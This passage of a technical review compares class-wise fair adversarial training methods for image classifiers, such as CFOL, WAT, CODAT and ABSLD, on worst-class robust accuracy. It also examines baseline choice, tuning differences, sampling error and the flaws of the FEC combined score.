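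These are single runs, and results vary enough between seeds that both the remaining 4.0 points and the 5.1 points that standard training gained could be partly luck. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* chose every method's checkpoint by the mean of average and worst-class robust accuracy, and its standard ResNet-18 still reached only 21.0% on the worst class under PGD.

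On CIFAR-100, choosing by the worst class raised standard training from zero to two correct images in its worst class, but lowered its accuracy over the 20 worst classes from 6.5% to 5.4%. CFOL stayed at four correct images in its worst class. The accuracy of a single small class is probably too noisy to choose by.

### Fixed weights

If a fixed set of class weights worked as well as CFOL, the repeated game would be unnecessary. Pethick and colleagues tested fixed weights derived from a first run. These did not help, except that they raised the average over the two worst classes from 24.0% to 27.6% in one of the two settings. The baseline had an unfair advantage because its weights came from test-set accuracies, but those weights were nearly equal.

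A formula based on each class's own accuracy may also be the wrong way to set fixed weights. Pethick and colleagues cite earlier work by Tian and colleagues, who improved accuracy on one class by changing the weight of a different one. This makes sense if the model confuses the two classes with each other, as it does cats and dogs.

A better test would run CFOL, average its class weights over the run, and train a new network with those weights fixed. If the new network did as well, the benefit would come from the weights rather than from adapting them during training. Li and Liu's experiment with a single class weight suggests that fixed weights can help a lot, although it started from a weight below an equal share.

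### CODAT's comparison of all methods

Zhi and colleagues retrained the earlier methods under common settings (100 epochs and 10-step PGD), using each method's official code, and compared them with CODAT. The table gives the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, in per cent. BAT (balance adversarial training) is another method that reweights classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 average | CIFAR-10 worst | SVHN average | SVHN worst | STL-10 average | STL-10 worst |
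|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.0 | 18.8 | 47.3 | 31.9 | 33.9 | 5.8 |
| TRADES | 49.5 | 24.5 | 50.5 | 29.5 | 34.7 | 9.0 |
| FRL | 46.1 | 26.4 | 47.0 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 10.5 |
| BAT | 44.9 | 21.9 | 24.6 | 15.8 | 22.0 | 3.9 |
| CFOL | 43.0 | 22.1 | 37.0 | 27.6 | 23.0 | 6.1 |
| WAT | 46.8 | 30.9 | 47.0 | 33.3 | 29.7 | 11.6 |
| CODAT | 46.6 | 32.3 | 46.3 | 38.6 | 29.5 | 13.3 |

CODAT's result on CIFAR-10 is the best evidence here that a class-level objective matters. CODAT uses the same attack and cross-entropy loss as standard training, yet its worst class is 13.5 points better and its average only 0.4 points lower. Most of the improvement is on cats and deer. The natural control would be CODAT with a radius of zero, trained several times with the same rule for choosing the checkpoint, but the smallest radius Zhi and colleagues tested was 0.1.

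WAT's lead over standard training is almost as large, at 12.1 points, but WAT builds on TRADES, which gains 5.7 points on its own. Nearly half of WAT's lead therefore comes from TRADES rather than from class weights.

CFOL does poorly, with lower worst-class accuracy than TRADES. Its worst-class lead over standard training depends heavily on the attack, ranging from only 3.3 points under AutoAttack to 10.3 under 100-step PGD. In CFOL's own paper, the lead was about eight points under both PGD and AutoAttack. Zhi and colleagues found that with the larger WideResNet-34-10, CFOL beat standard training by 5.5 points in worst-class accuracy and 0.7 in average accuracy.

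The STL-10 result is harder to believe. CFOL's average falls from 33.9% to 23.0%, whereas in the CFOL paper it rose slightly under PGD. The class weights can hardly explain an 11-point drop, because they stay close to the uniform value of 0.10. STL-10 has only 5,000 training images, so over 100 epochs at a step size of $2\times10^{-6}$, the scores of two classes can differ by only about 1, even if the network always misclassifies one and never the other. Half of the total weight is always split equally among the classes, so each class's weight stays between about 0.07 and 0.17.

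A more likely cause is some other difference in the set-up. Pethick and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with 7-step attacks and stronger weight decay, and their data augmentation included small rotations and colour changes. CFOL's average also falls by ten points on SVHN, and BAT loses even more on both datasets. We can therefore conclude little about the objectives of CFOL and BAT from these results.

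Zhi and colleagues also had more reason to tune CODAT than to tune its competitors. They tried 20 values of its radius on CIFAR-10 and chose one for the ResNet-18 and another for the WideResNet. They ran CFOL at its published step size, which Pethick and colleagues had chosen for a run twice as long. Such uneven tuning is common and need not involve bad faith, since researchers know best how to tune their own method.

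Choosing the best of many settings also tends to favor lucky runs. Suppose five of the 20 radii were equally good and worst-class accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the five would then average about 3.5 points above their true accuracy. The paper mentions no validation set, so the reported accuracy may include some of this luck. That could account for CODAT's 1.4-point lead over WAT on CIFAR-10, but not for its 13.5-point lead over standard training.

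### WAT against different baselines

WAT allows a more direct check, because four papers compare it with TRADES on CIFAR-10. The table shows AutoAttack results.

| Paper | Network | TRADES, worst class (%) | WAT, worst class (%) | Gain (points) | Change in average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Liu | ResNet-18 | 21.7 | 30.1 | 8.4 | −2.6 |
| Zhi and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 24.5 | 30.9 | 6.4 | −2.7 |
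| *Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* | ResNet-18 | 25.9 | 29.5 | 3.6 | −2.2 |
| Jin and colleagues | Preact-ResNet-18 | 20.7 | 30.7 | 10.0 | −2.9 |
| Li and Liu | WideResNet-34-10 | 20.9 | 30.7 | 9.8 | −2.1 |
| Zhi and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 27.7 | 30.3 | 2.6 | −2.1 |

WAT's worst-class accuracy varies little, from 29.5% to 30.9%, while that of TRADES ranges from 20.7% to 27.7%. The size of WAT's gain therefore depends almost entirely on the TRADES baseline. WAT consistently lowers average accuracy by two to three points.

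The 3.6-point gain comes from the paper that considered worst-class accuracy when choosing every method's checkpoint. It is close to the 4.0-point lead that CFOL keeps under a similar rule. The papers differ in other ways, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but both results suggest a gain of only a few points over a well-chosen baseline.

WAT's average accuracy on CIFAR-100 varies even more between papers. Under AutoAttack, it is 26.0% in Zhi and colleagues' experiments, 22.9% in Jin and colleagues', and 17.5% in the soft-label paper. Repeated runs of the same program would normally differ by far less than 8.5 points, so the papers must have used different settings or implementations.

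### Test-set sampling error

Some of the leads in these tables are small enough to be due to the choice of test images. If a class has $n$ test images and a true robust accuracy of $a$, its measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} .$$

For a CIFAR-10 class with 1,000 test images and an accuracy of 30%, the standard error of the accuracy is 1.45 percentage points. The difference between two methods has a standard error of about 2 points if their worst classes are different. If the worst class is the same, the standard error depends on how many of its images only one of the two networks classifies correctly. With 300 such images, it is $\sqrt{300}\approx17$ images, or 1.7 points, which is larger than CODAT's 14-image lead over WAT.

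CODAT's 1.6-point lead over WAT on STL-10 is also weak evidence, because each class has 800 test images and the standard error at 13% accuracy is 1.2 points. Its 5.3-point lead on SVHN is well outside the sampling error, since the classes average about 2,600 test images, but a single pair of runs doesn't show how much results vary between seeds.

Each CIFAR-100 class has 100 test images, so one image changes a class's accuracy by one percentage point. Under AutoAttack, Zhi and colleagues report a worst-class accuracy of 2% for CODAT and CFOL and 1% for all five other methods, a difference of one image. Averaging over the ten worst classes uses 1,000 images and gives a standard error of about 0.6 points. On that measure, the soft-label paper reports 3.2% for TRADES and 3.8% for WAT, a gap still too small to show which method is better.

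Sampling error slightly lowers measured worst-class accuracy, just as batch noise raises the highest measured class loss during training. If four CIFAR-10 classes all had a true accuracy of 30%, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 28.5% on average. This bias almost disappears when one class is clearly the hardest. So when a method makes several hard classes equally robust, the measurement understates its true worst-class accuracy by a point or so.

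### What the combined scores hide

Zhi and colleagues combine average and worst-class accuracy into a single score, the fairness elasticity coefficient (FEC). It equals $e^{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the measure that Li and Liu use for WAT, so the two scores always rank methods in the same order.

Let $B$ and $B_{\text{wc}}$ be the baseline's average and worst-class accuracy, and let $A$ and $A_{\text{wc}}$ be the new method's. Rearranging the definition of $\rho$ shows what the scores reward:

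$$\rho=\frac{A_{\text{wc}}}{B_{\text{wc}}}+\frac{A}{B}-2 .$$

This is a weighted sum of the two accuracies, in which the baseline sets the weights. One point of worst-class accuracy counts as much as $B/B_{\text{wc}}$ points of average accuracy. With standard training as the baseline, evaluated under AutoAttack, that is 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.9 on STL-10. On CIFAR-100 it is 22 points, so one image in the worst class counts as much as about 2,200 images elsewhere in the test set. The lower the baseline's worst-class accuracy, the more average accuracy a method may give up to improve it, though nobody has argued that the trade-off should work this way.

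FEC can be higher for a method that improves the worst class less. On CIFAR-100, CFOL had an FEC of 2.55, although it classified just one more image correctly in the worst class and about 145 fewer over the whole test set. On CIFAR-10, WAT gained 12.1 points on the worst class but had an FEC of 1.89.

A method can also go from success to failure when the baseline changes. The next table shows the CIFAR-10 scores recalculated from the same accuracies, with TRADES as the baseline.

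| Method | FEC against standard training | FEC against TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| CFOL | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| WAT | 1.89 | 1.23 |
| CODAT | 2.03 | 1.30 |

Relative gains also depend on the baseline. Pethick and colleagues write that CFOL's advantage is even clearer under AutoAttack, where it improves worst-class accuracy by more than 60%. That gain was 8.1 percentage points, slightly less than the 8.5 points under PGD. The relative gain is larger only because the baseline was 12.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 23.5% under PGD.

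A score for one attack also doesn't show any loss of accuracy on clean images. On clean CIFAR-10 images, CODAT's average accuracy is 3.2 points lower than that of standard training and its worst-class accuracy is only one point higher, which gives an FEC of 0.98. Reporting average and worst-class accuracy separately, for both clean and attacked images, avoids all of these problems.

### Methods without a maximum over classes

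If methods with no worst-class objective achieve similar gains, the min-max formulation is probably not essential. The simplest example changes only the training labels. Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct class from 1 to $1-s$ and divides $s$ among the other classes. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* compared $s = 0.2$ for every class with $s = 0.05$ for hard classes and $s = 0.35$ for easy ones. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the class-specific labels raised worst-class robust accuracy under PGD from 24.2% to 30.2% and average robust accuracy from 52.1% to 52.4%.

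Class-specific smoothing works somewhat like class weights. With cross-entropy, the upward push on the network's raw score for the correct class equals the target minus the current probability. At a probability of 0.65, an image from an easy class with a target of 0.65 gets no push, while an image from a hard class with a target of 0.95 still gets a push of 0.30. The hard class therefore gains influence as the easy one is learned, without any explicit weight. The experiment did not include AutoAttack, so the gain may be smaller against stronger attacks.

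This seems to conflict with DPLS, which softens the labels of hard images and also improved the hard classes. The two methods treat many of the same images in opposite ways. But DPLS distinguishes between images within a class, and its effect on the single worst class is unknown.

Anti-bias soft label distillation (ABSLD) adjusts the labels automatically. A large robust network, the teacher, supplies a probability for every class, and a smaller network learns to match these probabilities under attack. Dividing the teacher's raw outputs by a temperature $T$ before converting them to probabilities makes the labels softer when $T$ is high and sharper when it is low. ABSLD gives each class its own temperature and updates it after every epoch:

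$$T_k\leftarrow T_k-0.1\,\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\max_j|R_j-\bar R|}.$$

ABSLD gives sharper labels to classes with above-average risk. The paper's AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 allow a comparison with RSLAD, the plain distillation method that ABSLD builds on.

| Method | Average (%) | Worst class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.2 | 25.9 |
| WAT | 46.0 | 29.5 |
| RSLAD | 51.3 | 25.5 |
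| ABSLD | 50.3 | 31.0 |

ABSLD scores higher than WAT on both the worst class and the average, but its higher average comes from the teacher. Compared with RSLAD, the class temperatures raise the worst class by 5.5 points and lower the average by 1.0. This is a much better tradeoff than WAT's, which raises the worst class by 3.6 points and lowers the average by 2.2. The ABSLD paper also reports further improvement from class weights and larger perturbations for hard classes, which suggests that adjusting labels and adjusting weights have somewhat different effects.

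Jin and colleagues work with the confusion matrix, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of attacked images of class $j$ that the network labels $i$, with zeros on the diagonal. Each column sums to the robust error of one class, so the largest column sum is the worst-class error. They penalize the matrix's spectral norm instead:

$$\|C\|_2=\max_{\|u\|=\|v\|=1}\ \sum_{i,j}u_i\,C_{ij}\,v_j .$$

This method also reweights errors, although Jin and colleagues present it as an alternative to explicit reweighting. The derivative of the norm with respect to $C_{ij}$ is $u_iv_j$, where $u$ and $v$ are the maximizing vectors, so the penalty gives the most weight to confusions that involve the most error-prone classes. It also contains a maximum, taken over unit-length vectors instead of class weights. The main difference from explicit reweighting is that the penalty can treat cats mistaken for dogs differently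 from cats mistaken for ships.

The theory behind the penalty is looser than it appears. It bounds the worst-class error by a constant $\nu$ times the spectral norm, plus a term for the model and training set. Jin and colleagues generated a million random ten-class matrices and found that $\nu$ never had to exceed 1.16. However, $\nu$ has to be 3 if only one class has errors and they are spread evenly over the other nine. The bound also requires more than $8K$ training images in the smallest class, where $K$ is the number of classes. CIFAR-100 doesn't meet this requirement, because it has 500 images per class and would need more than 800.

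The penalty still works well in practice. Two epochs of fine-tuning raised the worst-class accuracy of a TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10 under AutoAttack from 23.2% to 36.3%, and the average from 52.5% to 53.5%. From the same starting point, FRL and FAAL both came within a point of that worst-class accuracy, so the choice of method made little difference to it. When Jin and colleagues trained a Preact-ResNet-18 from scratch, their method reached 33.8% or 34.9%, depending on one setting, compared with 33.7% for FAAL. These differences are within sampling error.

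Other recent work is harder to compare. *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) added labels for image transformations and greatly reduced the average error on ImageNet under PGD. However, the standard deviation between classes fell only from 15.8 to 15.3 points, and the paper doesn't report worst-class accuracy. *GF-Score* also lists Mou and colleagues (2025) and Zhu and colleagues (2026) among concurrent work on differences between classes, but doesn't describe their methods or results.

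### Better training overall

Adding training data can match a class-level method on worst-class accuracy, if enough data and computing time are available. Jin and colleagues tested a WideResNet-28-10 that Pang and colleagues (2022) had trained with a million synthetic images and no class-level method. Its worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack was 33.8%, about the same as the 33.4% of CODAT's larger WideResNet-34-10. Its average accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 50.2% for CODAT.

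Even with more data, the worst class was still 27 points below the average. *GF-Score* examined 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks with a measure that requires no attack and found that cat was the weakest class in 13 of them. The more robust networks also tended to have larger differences between classes.

Class-level methods can still help such a network. Two epochs of fine-tuning with the spectral penalty raised the WideResNet-28-10's worst-class accuracy from 33.8% to 36.3% without lowering the average. A stronger setting raised it to 37.8% but lowered the average by half a point. Jin and colleagues did not report results for two epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, so some of the 2.5-to-4-point gain may come from the extra training.
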